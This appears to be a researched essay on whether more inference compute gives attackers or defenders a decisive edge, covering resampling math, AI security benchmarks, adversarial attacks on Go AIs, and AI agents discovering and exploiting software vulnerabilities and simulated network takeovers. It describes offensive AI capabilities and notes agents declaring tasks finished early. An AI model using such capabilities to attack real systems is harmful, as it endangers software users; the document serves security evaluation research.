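# Does more inference compute buy a decisive advantage in adversarial AI contests?

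## Inference compute and why it pays where answers can be checked

Inference compute, also called test-time compute, is the computation that a trained AI model uses while it works on a task. A developer uses training compute once, to build the model. Whoever runs the model afterwards pays for inference and can choose to buy more. Inference compute is usually measured in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. This measure is rough because a model on a long task rereads much of the same text, and the hardware can reuse earlier work on it. With more tokens, a model can reason for longer before it answers, start again after a failure, or follow up more leads. Researchers call it inference scaling when results improve as inference compute increases.

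Inference compute matters for security because attackers and defenders can both buy it. If more of it reliably brought more success, the richer side could expect to find software flaws first, win the struggle over a network, and fool the fraud filter or catch the fraud. How far that holds depends on how success grows with spending, which depends heavily on how easily someone can tell that an answer is right. A checker is anything that shows this, such as a software test that runs or a break-in that works.

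### Budgets, attempts and some security vocabulary

In most of the evidence, the model works as an agent, meaning that software runs it in a loop where it issues a command, reads the result and decides on the next step. The operator sets a token budget, which is the most text the model may read and write in one attempt, and the attempt ends when the budget runs out. A capability curve plots the model's success rate against the compute it may use. The marginal return is the extra success from the next unit of compute.

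Too small a token budget can almost completely hide an agent's ability. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), one agent with a cap of 115,000 output tokens passed 1 of 48 runs in which it had to construct a simulation. With the cap doubled, it passed 32 of 62 runs. In a small control batch, the instructions still stated the old cap while the software enforced the new one. All four runs passed, so the gain came from the extra tokens rather than from telling the agent about them. Doubling the cap also cut the energy used per solved task by a factor of at least eight, because failed runs use energy too.

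An operator can use inference compute serially, in one long attempt, or in parallel, across many separate attempts. A long attempt lets the agent build on what it has found and fix its mistakes. Separate attempts help when an early mistake would ruin the rest of an attempt.

A vulnerability is a flaw that weakens security, an exploit is a working method of using it, and a patch is a change that removes the flaw. Evaluators measure hacking skill with capture-the-flag tasks, which are self-contained exercises solved by retrieving a hidden string. For attacks that need many steps, they build simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. A security operations centre is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and investigates alerts. Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weak points before an enemy does.

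### Two hundred tries, with and without a checker

Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. Two both fail with probability (1 − p)^2, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is what remains:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p = 2%, a model nearly always fails on a single try, but its chance of at least one success is 64% in fifty tries (1 − 0.98^50) and 98% in two hundred. Each further try multiplies the chance that every try fails by 0.98, so on a single task that chance falls exponentially. A survey of capability measures by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, cites the rule that the expected cost of a success is the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. At $10 a try, a success on this task costs $500 on average.

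All of this assumes a way to check answers. For example, an attacker who tries 200 exploits on a server learns at once whether one worked and can discard the rest.

Without the checker, the operator still has 200 candidates, about four of them right, but can't tell which. The base rate, or the share of candidates that are right, is 2%. A specialist examining them in random order would go through about forty before reaching a right one, and would then have to recognise it. At an hour each, that takes a working week. Generating another 200 candidates would give the specialist more to sort through without making a right one easier to find.

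Many real checkers lie between these extremes, because they let some wrong answers through. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for this case. Let the checker accept a right answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f, and let the operator hand in one accepted answer at random. A single try then produces an accepted right answer with probability a = tp, and an accepted answer of any kind with probability s = tp + f(1 − p). After N tries, the chance that the operator hands in a right answer is

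(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

As N grows, the bracketed term approaches one, so the chance of success approaches a/s and cannot exceed it. For the 2% model, a checker that passes every right answer and one wrong answer in twenty sets this ceiling at 29%. Ten tries reach 15% and fifty reach 28%, so further tries add almost nothing. Raising the ceiling to 95% requires a checker that passes only about one wrong answer in a thousand. A model that is right less often needs a stricter checker to reach the same ceiling.

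*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found such ceilings with the models of that time. The researchers let models retry programming exercises until the code passed the ordinary tests, then ran a much fuller set of tests. Weaker models more often wrote code that passed the ordinary tests but failed the fuller ones. Even with unlimited attempts, some of them could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o. When the researchers penalized each wrong answer submitted, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with computation treated as free, and in some settings it was zero.

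Operators without a checker can take a majority vote among the candidates or let another model choose, but neither method keeps improving for long as the budget grows. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), by Bradley Brown and colleagues, a small model produced at least one right answer to 82.9% of a set of mathematics problems with 100 samples each, and to 98.44% with 10,000. Majority voting and selection by scoring models stopped improving at about 100 samples. Iyengar puts the accuracy of majority voting on these problems near 43%. The gap between producing a right answer and picking it persists in newer work. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), going from 8 to 16 candidates raised the share of problems with at least one right answer from 60% to 69%, while the share on which the system picked a right answer stayed at 38%.

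Spending more compute on checking answers helps only sometimes. In the data Iyengar analysed, a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight AI judges, so asking more judges repeated the mistake. The judges' errors overlapped less on a set of science questions, where getting nine opinions instead of one improved results by as much as 4.8 percentage points.

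### Why each gain costs ten times the last

The repeated-attempts formula describes a single task, and the average success rate across many tasks rises much more slowly. The small model in Iyengar's data solved an average mathematics problem 27% of the time, which would give 96% success in ten tries if all the problems were equally hard. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

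Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain the slowdown by the spread of difficulty. Four imaginary tasks are enough to show the mechanism. Let the model's chance per try be 20% on the easiest and a tenth of that on each harder one:

| Tries per task | Chance 20% | Chance 2% | Chance 0.2% | Chance 0.02% | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
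| 10 | 89% | 18% | 2% | 0.2% | 27% |
| 100 | 100% | 87% | 18% | 2% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 86% | 18% | 76% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 86% | 97% |

Each row represents ten times the spending of the row above it and adds between 20 and 25 points. Once the budget is large enough for a given task, the chance of failing it falls exponentially with further spending, but the remaining tasks need ever larger budgets. The overall growth is log-linear, meaning that success rises in a straight line when spending is plotted on a logarithmic scale. A side that spends ten times as much as its rival is one step ahead on such a curve, while a side that spends twice as much is less than a third of a step ahead.

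Schaeffer and colleagues show that the hardest tasks determine how quickly failures decline with more tries. If the number of tasks with success chance p per try is proportional to p^(b − 1) near zero, the average failure rate after k tries eventually falls in proportion to k^(−b). With b = 0.3, ten times as many tries halve the failure rate. A set of tasks without a tail of very hard ones does not show this slow decline, so the benefit of more tries depends as much on the mix of tasks as on the model.

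Agents on security tasks show much the same curve when they use more compute serially. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured this with the security company Irregular and reported the results in a March 2026 post, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Agents solved around 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The runs cost only about $10 on average and always less than $60.

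On hard tasks, the cost per success (the total bill divided by the number of successes) first fell as the budget grew, then rose. AISI attributes the rise to runs in which the model has already made a fatal error or met a problem it cannot solve, so extra tokens only prolong the failure. AISI also warns that its samples were large enough to show the trend but too small to estimate the success rates precisely.

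### What happened on seven benchmarks

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI, June 2026) provides the broadest measurement. It covers up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Six models, three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI, were tested on the five benchmarks outside security. For the two security benchmarks, the researchers reused earlier AISI runs of ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks and five models on a cyber range. Each model made five attempts at every task under each set of conditions. Token caps ranged from 5 million to 100 million, and when the text grew too long for a model to process at once, the software replaced the older part with a summary.

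In the non-security tests, a model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half the attempts, the software only acknowledged each answer. In the other half, it reported whether the answer was right, as a checker would, or how many points the answer earned if the test was the medical benchmark. All the security runs included this kind of feedback.

On the capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, by which McFadyen and colleagues mean that success was rising by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that an AI judge grades against doctors' criteria, all six models were flat within the customary 16,000 tokens. Raising the cap to 10 million added 0.3 points. The other benchmarks fall between, as these average gains in points show:

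| Benchmark | From usual budget to highest tested | Gain from larger budget | Gain from resubmitting, no feedback | Gain from resubmitting, with feedback | Ten short attempts against one long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1M to 10M tokens | 11.7 | 5.3 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5M | 11.9 | 9.3 | 25.2 | 18.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3M to 10M | 1.3 | 8.4 | 12.4 | 6.3 |
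| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16M to 30M | 0.3 | 12.7 | 16.0 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10M | 0.3 | 12.7 | 15.7 | 28.3 |

The gains from larger budgets can't be used to rank the subjects, because their usual budgets differ so much. Software engineers already test with many millions of tokens, so the last doubling adds little.

The resubmission columns best isolate the value of a checker. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points when the model was told whether its answer was right and 9.3 points when it was not. Models had no tools on that benchmark, so they could not test their guesses themselves. On the command-line tasks, an agent can run its own work and see what breaks, which is probably why outside feedback added less there. Even so, models needed only 5 submissions to get 90% of the gain with feedback, compared with 14 without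 it.

The scoring rule limits what we can conclude from these figures, because an attempt counted as a success if any of its submissions was right, whether or not the model would have chosen that answer as its final one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission in the runs without feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then moved away from it, and did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro. The rule therefore overstates how useful the models are when real users can't check the answers, as when a patient gets ten replies and can't tell which one is excellent. It matters little for capture-the-flag tasks, where finding the hidden string shows that the attempt succeeded. A small pilot by the same researchers suggests that a model can choose the best submission well enough to recover much of the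 loss on some benchmarks.

HealthBench also has the largest figure in the last column, a 28-point advantage for ten short attempts over one long one. Part of that may come from grading errors, because keeping the best of ten tends to select attempts that the AI judge scored too high. The researchers found the judge's errors on that benchmark large but not biased in either direction, and argue that they cancel on average, but averaging doesn't remove the errors from a score picked for being the highest.

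For all the curves, the researchers took the success rate at each token budget from runs with a much higher cap. METR points out that an agent may plan differently when it knows its budget is small, so a model capped at one million tokens might not match the score the curve shows for that budget.

### One long attempt or many short ones

McFadyen and colleagues found that, with the same total token budget, ten short attempts began to outperform one long attempt at about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench and 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam. On the three benchmarks where an agent works step by step with tools, this happened only at 5 million tokens or more. Repeating an attempt doesn't help if each one is too short to make progress. The newest models also benefited least from separate attempts, and on the mathematics benchmark three of them did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

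At still larger budgets, the long attempt loses its advantage. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, compared the return on a longer attempt with the return on more independent attempts, which can be calculated in advance. Among n + m independent attempts by the same system, each is equally likely to be the best, so the best of n beats the best of m with odds of n to m. On the Elo scale used in chess, 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one. Making ten times as many independent attempts therefore adds exactly 400 points, whatever the task.

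Liu and colleagues gave four coding agents 100 million tokens per session on 14 open-ended problems with automatic scoring. At small budgets, several agents gained faster than the 400-point line, presumably because they were learning from their errors. By the largest budgets, every agent had fallen below it in the pooled results. On a shape-packing puzzle, the crossover for the model Kimi K2.7 came at 38 million tokens, so the researchers predicted that splitting 100 million tokens across three sessions would work best. Three sessions beat one long session by 264 points, winning about 82% of comparisons, and beat ten short sessions by 355 points, winning about 89%. The researchers suspect that an agent commits early to one approach and finds it increasingly hard to abandon. In contrast, the best human contestants in programming competitions lasting 10 to 14 days gained more from each successive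 doubling of their time.

### Longer tasks and newer models

AISI's July 2026 post *More compute, more capability* measures the effect of token budgets in human working time. A model's 80% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models on capture-the-flag tasks, increasing the budget twentyfold, from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, lengthened the horizon about sevenfold, from about 2 hours to about 14.

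This reflects a pattern across 78 security tasks and 211 software tasks, in which tasks that take people longer also take more tokens, even in the successful run that uses the fewest. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour's work, and billions on a week's work. AISI fits a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. The round figures are consistent with this if human time grows as tokens raised to that power, which means a task ten times as long needs 10 to 27 times the tokens. The scatter is wide, and other subjects may differ. For GPT-5.4 on the puzzles in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), tokens grew more slowly than human time, as human time to the power 0.644, although that fit excludes puzzles the model usually failed.

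Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* distinguishes spending more on a larger task from spending more on the same task. A person also costs more for a week than for an hour, and that isn't a diminishing return. By this account, a model's costs at first rise in step with human costs, but its returns level off beyond some length of task. Better models push that point further out. The essay's charts use invented data, so it offers a way to interpret the evidence but no new evidence. In a contest, the distinction implies that money might buy two different advantages, taking on larger operations and getting further against a particular target.

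Newer models gain more from a larger token budget, according to AISI. Over the same range of budgets, one recent model's horizon rose from 40 minutes to 4 hours, while the best models' rose to 14 hours. For models released over the past year, the trend in horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Data from McFadyen and colleagues support the link between later release and larger gains for capture-the-flag tasks, where later models gained markedly more from each tenfold increase in tokens, and for advanced mathematics and command-line work. The link was weak or absent on the other three benchmarks they examined.

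The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* is more doubtful. It finds that the largest useful inference budget has grown over time, but that the gain per token shows no consistent trend. In its data, making up for a tenfold cut in training compute takes about 25 times as much inference compute, though the ratio varies by task. Sometimes a weaker model does not catch up at all. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both Astra models broke through the institute's hardest cyber range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

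## What would make a compute lead decisive

Capability curves measure performance on fixed tasks. In a contest, the opponent can buy more compute too, so one side's curve cannot show who will win.

*Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026), an essay from April, argues that security now works like proof of work, the scheme in which Bitcoin miners race to solve a computational puzzle and each miner's chance of winning is proportional to the computation it contributes. To be secure, a defender must spend more tokens finding exploits than attackers will, and "You win by paying more." The essay's evidence is an AISI test in which models attempted a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, which cost $12,500 with Anthropic's Mythos model, and AISI saw no sign that progress was levelling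 off.

### Nearly certain to win, and too costly to offset

A decisive advantage is a lead that makes one side's victory nearly certain, no matter how much of its budget the rival spends. Let P(x, y) be the probability that a side spending x beats a rival spending y, and let B be the most the rival could afford. If "nearly certain" means 95%, then x is decisive when P(x, y) is at least 95% for every y up to B. The definition uses the rival's full budget rather than its current spending because a losing side has a strong reason to spend more.

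How big a lead this takes depends on how strongly compute moves the odds. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) uses a simple formula for this, the Tullock contest success function:

P(x, y) = x^γ / (x^γ + y^γ)

The odds of winning depend only on the ratio of the two compute budgets and equal that ratio raised to the power γ. With γ = 1, twice the compute gives odds of two to one. The same rule holds when each side enters the best of several independent attempts. On the Elo scale, where 400 points mean odds of ten to one, γ is the number of points gained per tenfold increase in compute, divided by 400.

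| γ | Elo points per tenfold compute | Win chance with 2 times the compute | With 10 times | With 100 times | Lead needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 500 | 70% | 95% | 99.7% | 11 times |
| 1 | 400 | 67% | 91% | 99% | 19 times |
| 0.5 | 200 | 59% | 76% | 91% | 361 times |
| 0.25 | 100 | 54% | 64% | 76% | about 130,000 times |

Suppose γ is 1.25 and an attacker spends $100,000 against a defender's $10,000. The attacker wins about 95% of the time. If the defender could spend $50,000 instead, the attacker's chance would drop to 70%, so the original lead would not be decisive.

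Under the formula, if both sides multiply their compute by ten, their odds against each other stay the same. Both may still become far more capable, and a test of either one alone would show a large gain, so a higher success rate is easy to mistake for a decisive advantage.

The side that gains more from an extra unit of compute may still be the one losing. Under the same formula, one more unit raises a side's chance of winning by γP(1 − P) divided by the compute it already uses. With budgets of 100 and 10 units and γ = 1.25, the side with less compute loses about 19 contests in 20, but an extra unit raises its chance of winning by about 0.6 percentage points, compared with about 0.06 for the other side.

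A head start lasts only until the rival buys the same compute or gets the same model. Anthropic gave makers of critical software access to Mythos before the public so that they could harden their systems first. A head start is decisive only if the contest ends before the rival catches up, for instance because the attacker has already copied the data it wanted.

Whether a compute lead is decisive also depends on what counts as winning. A defender who must win twenty independent contests, with a 95% chance of winning each, has a 64% chance of losing at least one (1 − 0.95^20).

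### What compute bought in Hex, Go and chess

Board games gave researchers a clean way to measure compute leads, because the rules are fixed and wins can be counted. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) used Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a diamond-shaped board. Jones trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 using AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing itself. Saved versions from every stage of training then played about 700 million games against each other.

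Between random play and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points. A program with ten times the compute therefore had odds of 10^(500/400), or about 18 to 1, and won about 95% of games. Doubling the compute adds 500 × log10(2), or about 150 points, which means winning 70% of games. Jones gives this as roughly two-thirds and points out that the player with twice the compute would win exactly two-thirds of the time in a toy model where each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. Jones says the match may be a coincidence. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago.

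The 500 points are a return on training compute, though, while an AlphaZero program uses inference compute to search through possible continuations before each move. In Hex, ten times the training could replace about fifteen times the search. That would make fifteen times the search worth about 500 points and ten times worth about 425, enough to win 92% of games. This estimate holds only in the middle of the range, because each network's strength followed an S-curve as Jones raised the search from 1 position per move to 512, and flattened at the top.

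The gain in Go is similar. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates that one network would gain 834 points if it searched 80,000 positions per move instead of 1,600. That is about 490 points for each tenfold increase in search, although the estimate relies on extrapolation.

A tenfold lead in search was therefore close to decisive in these games, provided the rival lacked the compute to match it and neither side was near perfect play. In Hex, the training compute needed for perfect play rose sevenfold with each step up in board size. If both players have enough compute to play perfectly on a small board, a further lead would matter only on a larger one.

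Chess engines had come much closer to that ceiling by October 2021, when rebel13.nl's *time odds matches* set engines against copies of themselves with more thinking time. With sixteen times as long per move, Stockfish 14 scored only 66.8%, counting a draw as half a win. That is about 100 Elo points per tenfold increase in time, the bottom row of the table above. With twice as long (two seconds against one), it won about 13% of games, lost under 3% and drew the rest. The gain per doubling fell from 38 points to 24 by the step from 8 to 16 seconds. Fruit 2.1, an engine rated about 1,000 points lower, gained more than 110 points from every doubling.

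### The Go programs that lost to weak players

All these curves compare players trying to play well. Wang and colleagues instead trained a program only to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Their adversary played about a million games against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's neural network on any position to predict replies, but it could not read the network's parameters.

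Training the first adversary took 0.13% as much compute as training KataGo. When KataGo did not search, the adversary won 99.9% of games by getting it to pass early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This exploit no longer worked when KataGo searched 32 or more positions per move. A hand-written rule against early passing also stopped it, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against KataGo with that rule.

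Training against that patched version produced a much more stubborn attack. The new adversary, trained with 14% of KataGo's compute, got KataGo to build a ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically put its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Against this attack, deeper search helped only a little:

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
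|---|---|
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

KataGo was already stronger than any human when searching 4,096 positions per move, and searching 10 million takes more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. This increase of about 2,400 times raised KataGo's win rate from 3% to 28% against an adversary that searched 600 positions throughout. That is a gain of about 460 Elo points, or roughly 135 for each tenfold increase in search, compared with about 490 in ordinary play. The last two win rates come from 50 games each, so 135 is a rough figure, but the small samples can't explain so wide a gap.

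More search did not help the adversary either. It did best with 128 to 600 positions per move, and beyond that its results stayed level or got worse. It won by exploiting a weakness in the victim, found through training and access to the victim. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned how to exploit the weakness from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

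Yet amateurs could beat the adversary. Elo ratings rest on the assumption that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C, and that assumption failed here. A compute lead measured against ordinary opponents may therefore be a poor guide to results against an opponent that has searched for one particular weakness.

### What the defenders tried next

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move and 17.5% when it searched 100,000. This second attack took more compute for each point of win rate, so they thought that training KataGo on many more such games might eventually make the compute needed to exploit it prohibitive.

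Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that hope. They attacked later versions of KataGo, put another version through nine rounds of attack and repair, and built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. Each time they trained a fresh adversary against the finished defence:

| Defended program | New adversary's win rate (program searches 65,536 positions per move) | Adversary's training compute, as a share of the program's |
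|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds of attack and repair | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 467% |

The transformer result is weaker evidence than the others that attacks take little compute, because that program had little training and the adversary had more than four times as much. The second row is stronger evidence, because a new version of the ring attack still won more than half the games after KataGo's developer had added the earlier attacks to its training.

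More search protected the defended programs against some attacks. One adversary won 81% of games when the program that had gone through nine rounds searched 512 positions per move, but 4% when it searched 4,096. Tseng and colleagues propose measuring a program's inference-compute robustness, which is how fast its win rate against an attacker rises as it searches more. They compare this with how fast its win rate rises against a copy of itself with a fixed search budget. Against the strongest attacks, none of their defended programs improved nearly as fast as they did against copies of themselves.

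They conclude that the balance in Go favours attackers, but their compute figures are less one-sided than this suggests. The shares in the table compare the compute used for an attack with all the compute used on the defended program, including teaching it to play Go. Within the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as training against them. Stopping a fixed attack therefore takes little compute, and defenders need much more to find the next attack before someone else does.

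Two other approaches have had partial success. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that mixing two kinds of network layers cut the attack's estimated chance of success from 70% to 24%. The estimate is based on 24 recorded games by the original adversary, so it does not show how the network would fare against an attacker trained to beat it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that game-playing programs trained against a varied population of opponents were mostly harder to exploit than one trained alone. A dedicated attacker still learned to beat every one of them more than half the time.

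### Four premises and the first objection to each

For a lead in inference compute to decide contests between attackers and defenders, four things must hold together.

1. **More compute raises a side's success.** The gains can run out, as they nearly had for Stockfish. They can also fail to appear at all when the side has no checker.

2. **The rival cannot cancel the gain by spending too.** Often it can, and a defender who already knows the attack may need to spend far less than the attacker did. The proof-of-work essay itself expects companies that rely on the same open-source software to pay for securing it, and expects the market value of an exploit to set how much security costs.

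3. **Compute is the scarce input, rather than model quality, feedback, time, access or people.** The programmer antirez, in a reply to the proof-of-work analogy, objects that enough computation is guaranteed to solve a mining puzzle, whereas repeated runs of a model on the same code eventually stop turning up anything new. After that, the limit is how capable the model is.

4. **Results in tests carry over to real contests.** The Go adversaries trained against frozen copies that never changed their play, while a real opponent can notice an attack and respond. Even so, the human expert's wins on the public server show that a weakness found in the laboratory can work outside it.

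The third objection is the most serious, because it would mean that a rich side with a weak model could not make up for it by spending more on compute. antirez's example is a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that appears only when several conditions combine, including a missing check and a number that overflows. In antirez's trials, weak models sometimes flagged the parts but never understood how they fit together. If a model has zero chance of success on each try, more tries cannot help. The trials were informal and covered only one flaw, and no finite number of failures can show that the chance is zero rather than very small. But the AISI test behind the proof-of-work essay also gives the objection some support. Mythos took over the network in three of ten attempts, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with the same 100 million tokens and ten attempts each, never did.

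## Finding software flaws

Anyone with a copy of a program can search it for vulnerabilities. If the software is open source, attackers and defenders can run the same model on the same code. The two sides race to find the same flaws, defenders so they can patch them and attackers so they can keep them secret and use them.

To find a flaw, an agent first chooses where to look, because only some parts of a large program handle data from outside. It then forms a hypothesis, for instance that a function fails to check a number before using it. It builds an input to trigger the fault, runs the program on it, and checks whether the failure is a real weakness. SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* describes the Mythos model going from reading the code to writing the bug report without human help after the first prompt.

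The third step provides a good checker for many flaws, because a program that mishandles its memory often crashes. Other flaws break a rule that only the designers know, and the program keeps running normally.

### Where the tokens go

In *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, Lu and Chen (2026) ran four agents on ten tasks from CyberGym, a benchmark of real flaws in open-source C and C++ programs. Each agent received the vulnerable code, the point where outside data enters and some guidance on the input format. It had two hours to produce an input that crashed the program. Each agent attempted every task once on its own and once with each of four add-ons designed to save tokens. The 200 runs used 777 million tokens in total.

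Finding and understanding the relevant code took 43.1% of the tokens, and working out what might be wrong and how to trigger it took 17.3%. The same two activities accounted for 68.7% of the obstacles in the 67 failed runs, but there the second had the larger share (40% against 28%). Trouble with tools or with building the input made up only 9% of the obstacles. The two main activities are hard to separate, and a review of the labels moved about 13 percentage points of token share from the first to the second while leaving their sum almost unchanged.

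In 38 runs the agent never saw the result of any trial input, and all 38 failed. These agents had a checker but didn't get as far as using it.

| Agent (without add-ons) | Model | Tasks solved | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10 of 10 | $8.58 | $0.86 |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 8 of 10 | $21.43 | $2.68 |
| EnIGMA | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5 of 10 | $21.06 | $4.21 |
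| Cybench | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5 of 10 | $49.34 | $9.87 |

Three of these agents use the same model, so the software around it made a success with one agent cost eleven times as much as with another. Ten tasks is a small sample, but the runs with add-ons show the same pattern. OpenCode succeeded in all 50 of its runs, while EnIGMA and Cybench failed in 60 of their combined 100. Lu and Chen suspect that the two weaker agents cut off their own history too crudely and had to repeat work. The add-ons did not reliably help, since an agent with an add-on still succeeded and cost less in only 39 of 160 comparisons.

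Any crash counted as a success in these figures, even one caused by a flaw other than the one the benchmark targeted. That is fair for a contest, since both kinds of flaw are equally useful.

### Four times the cap, seven more points

In *AgentXploit*, Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested how a larger budget affects a general coding agent. Their benchmark contains 72 known flaws in 12 open-source projects for building AI agents. The agent had to find a flaw and exploit it, and a separate program checked whether the attack worked. They compared OpenAI's Codex with their own system, AgentXploit, in which one agent searches the code and keeps a written record of possible attack paths while a second agent tries them. Both systems used gpt-5.1-codex.

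| System | Token cap per task | Tokens used on average | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, default | 40,000 | 29,500 | 38.4% |
| Codex, fourfold cap | 160,000 | 92,000 | 45.8% |
| Codex, cap matched to AgentXploit | 108,000 on average | 76,000 | 46.3% |
| AgentXploit | varies by task | 108,000 | 59.3% |

Codex gained 7.4 points under the fourfold cap, but some of that gain may come from a change in its instructions rather than from the extra tokens. Under the default cap, 92 of its 133 failures happened because Codex declared itself finished, nearly always with budget left, and only 29 because it ran out. For the larger budgets, Liang and colleagues also told it to keep going until it succeeded or used up its budget.

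AgentXploit's 13-point lead over the matched Codex is not purely due to design either, because Codex left more of its allowance unused. But Codex did no better with 92,000 tokens per task under the fourfold cap than with 76,000, so another 16,000 would probably not have closed the gap.

AgentXploit had more trouble finding flaws than exploiting them. In the first of three runs, it failed on 29 tasks, and on 20 of those it never identified the flaw. When given a description of the flaw, the exploiting agent succeeded 88% of the time. AgentXploit also found eight flaws that were not on the benchmark's list, and it received no credit for them.

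These budgets are tiny by current standards. AISI's agents were still improving on hacking exercises at 50 million tokens, about 300 times the largest fixed cap here, so the AgentXploit figures are weak evidence about the budget at which gains level off. At these small budgets, though, how the search was organised probably mattered more than the size of the cap.

### When nothing crashes

A business-logic flaw lets a user do something that the application's own rules forbid, such as acting on someone else's account. The server's response can look exactly like its response to a legitimate request. In *Discovery or Memorization?*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 132 such flaws from real software and removed names and other clues that might let a model recall a published report. With 20 minutes and $5 per attempt, the best of six agents, Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded 23.1% of the time.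 Together, the six agents found 63 of the 132 flaws.

Yang and colleagues then took ten flaws that none of the six original models had found, raised the limits to 60 minutes and $50, and added two newer models. The models found three of the ten flaws, succeeding in eight of 160 attempts. Five of those eight attempts finished within the old limits, so at most three needed the higher ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the newer models, made four of the eight successful attempts. The test could not measure the ability of GPT-6 Astra, the other newer model, because its provider's safeguards blocked all 20 of its attempts.

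The missing checker partly explains the failures. Even in runs with feedback switched on, the benchmark confirmed a hit only after the agent had carried out the forbidden action, and gave no sign of progress before then. The most common failure in the main test, at 35% of 1,353 failed attempts, happened earlier, when the agent couldn't work out which rule the application was supposed to enforce and so didn't know what to test. In another 14%, it misjudged its own results. One GPT-5.6 Sol run used its whole hour and $27.62 on wrong ideas about password resets and login sessions.

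Giving the agents more information helped more than spending more money on them. Access to the source code raised the average success rate from 11.1% to 18.1%. On a subset of 20 flaws, restoring the software's name raised it from 21% to 41%, partly because the models had memorized published flaws. Real attackers usually know what software they are attacking, so the scores without names probably understate what these agents can do against familiar software, although memorizing published flaws doesn't help them find unreported ones.

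### What Mythos found, and for how much

AI models can be tested by having them search real software for flaws that nobody has reported. These flaws are called zero-days because the software's developers have had no days to fix them. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser, and that many of the flaws were ten or twenty years old.

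The published costs are low. According to SecureWorld, a thousand runs against OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, or a few hundred dollars per finding. One was the 27-year-old flaw that antirez used as an example. Natural 20's *Anthropic says its new AI model is too dangerous to release* puts the cost of the run that found it at under $50, but no one could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the fair figure is the cost of the whole search. Several hundred runs on the video library FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and found a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without triggering the flaw. Those tools also used computation, but they could not reason about which unusual input would matter.

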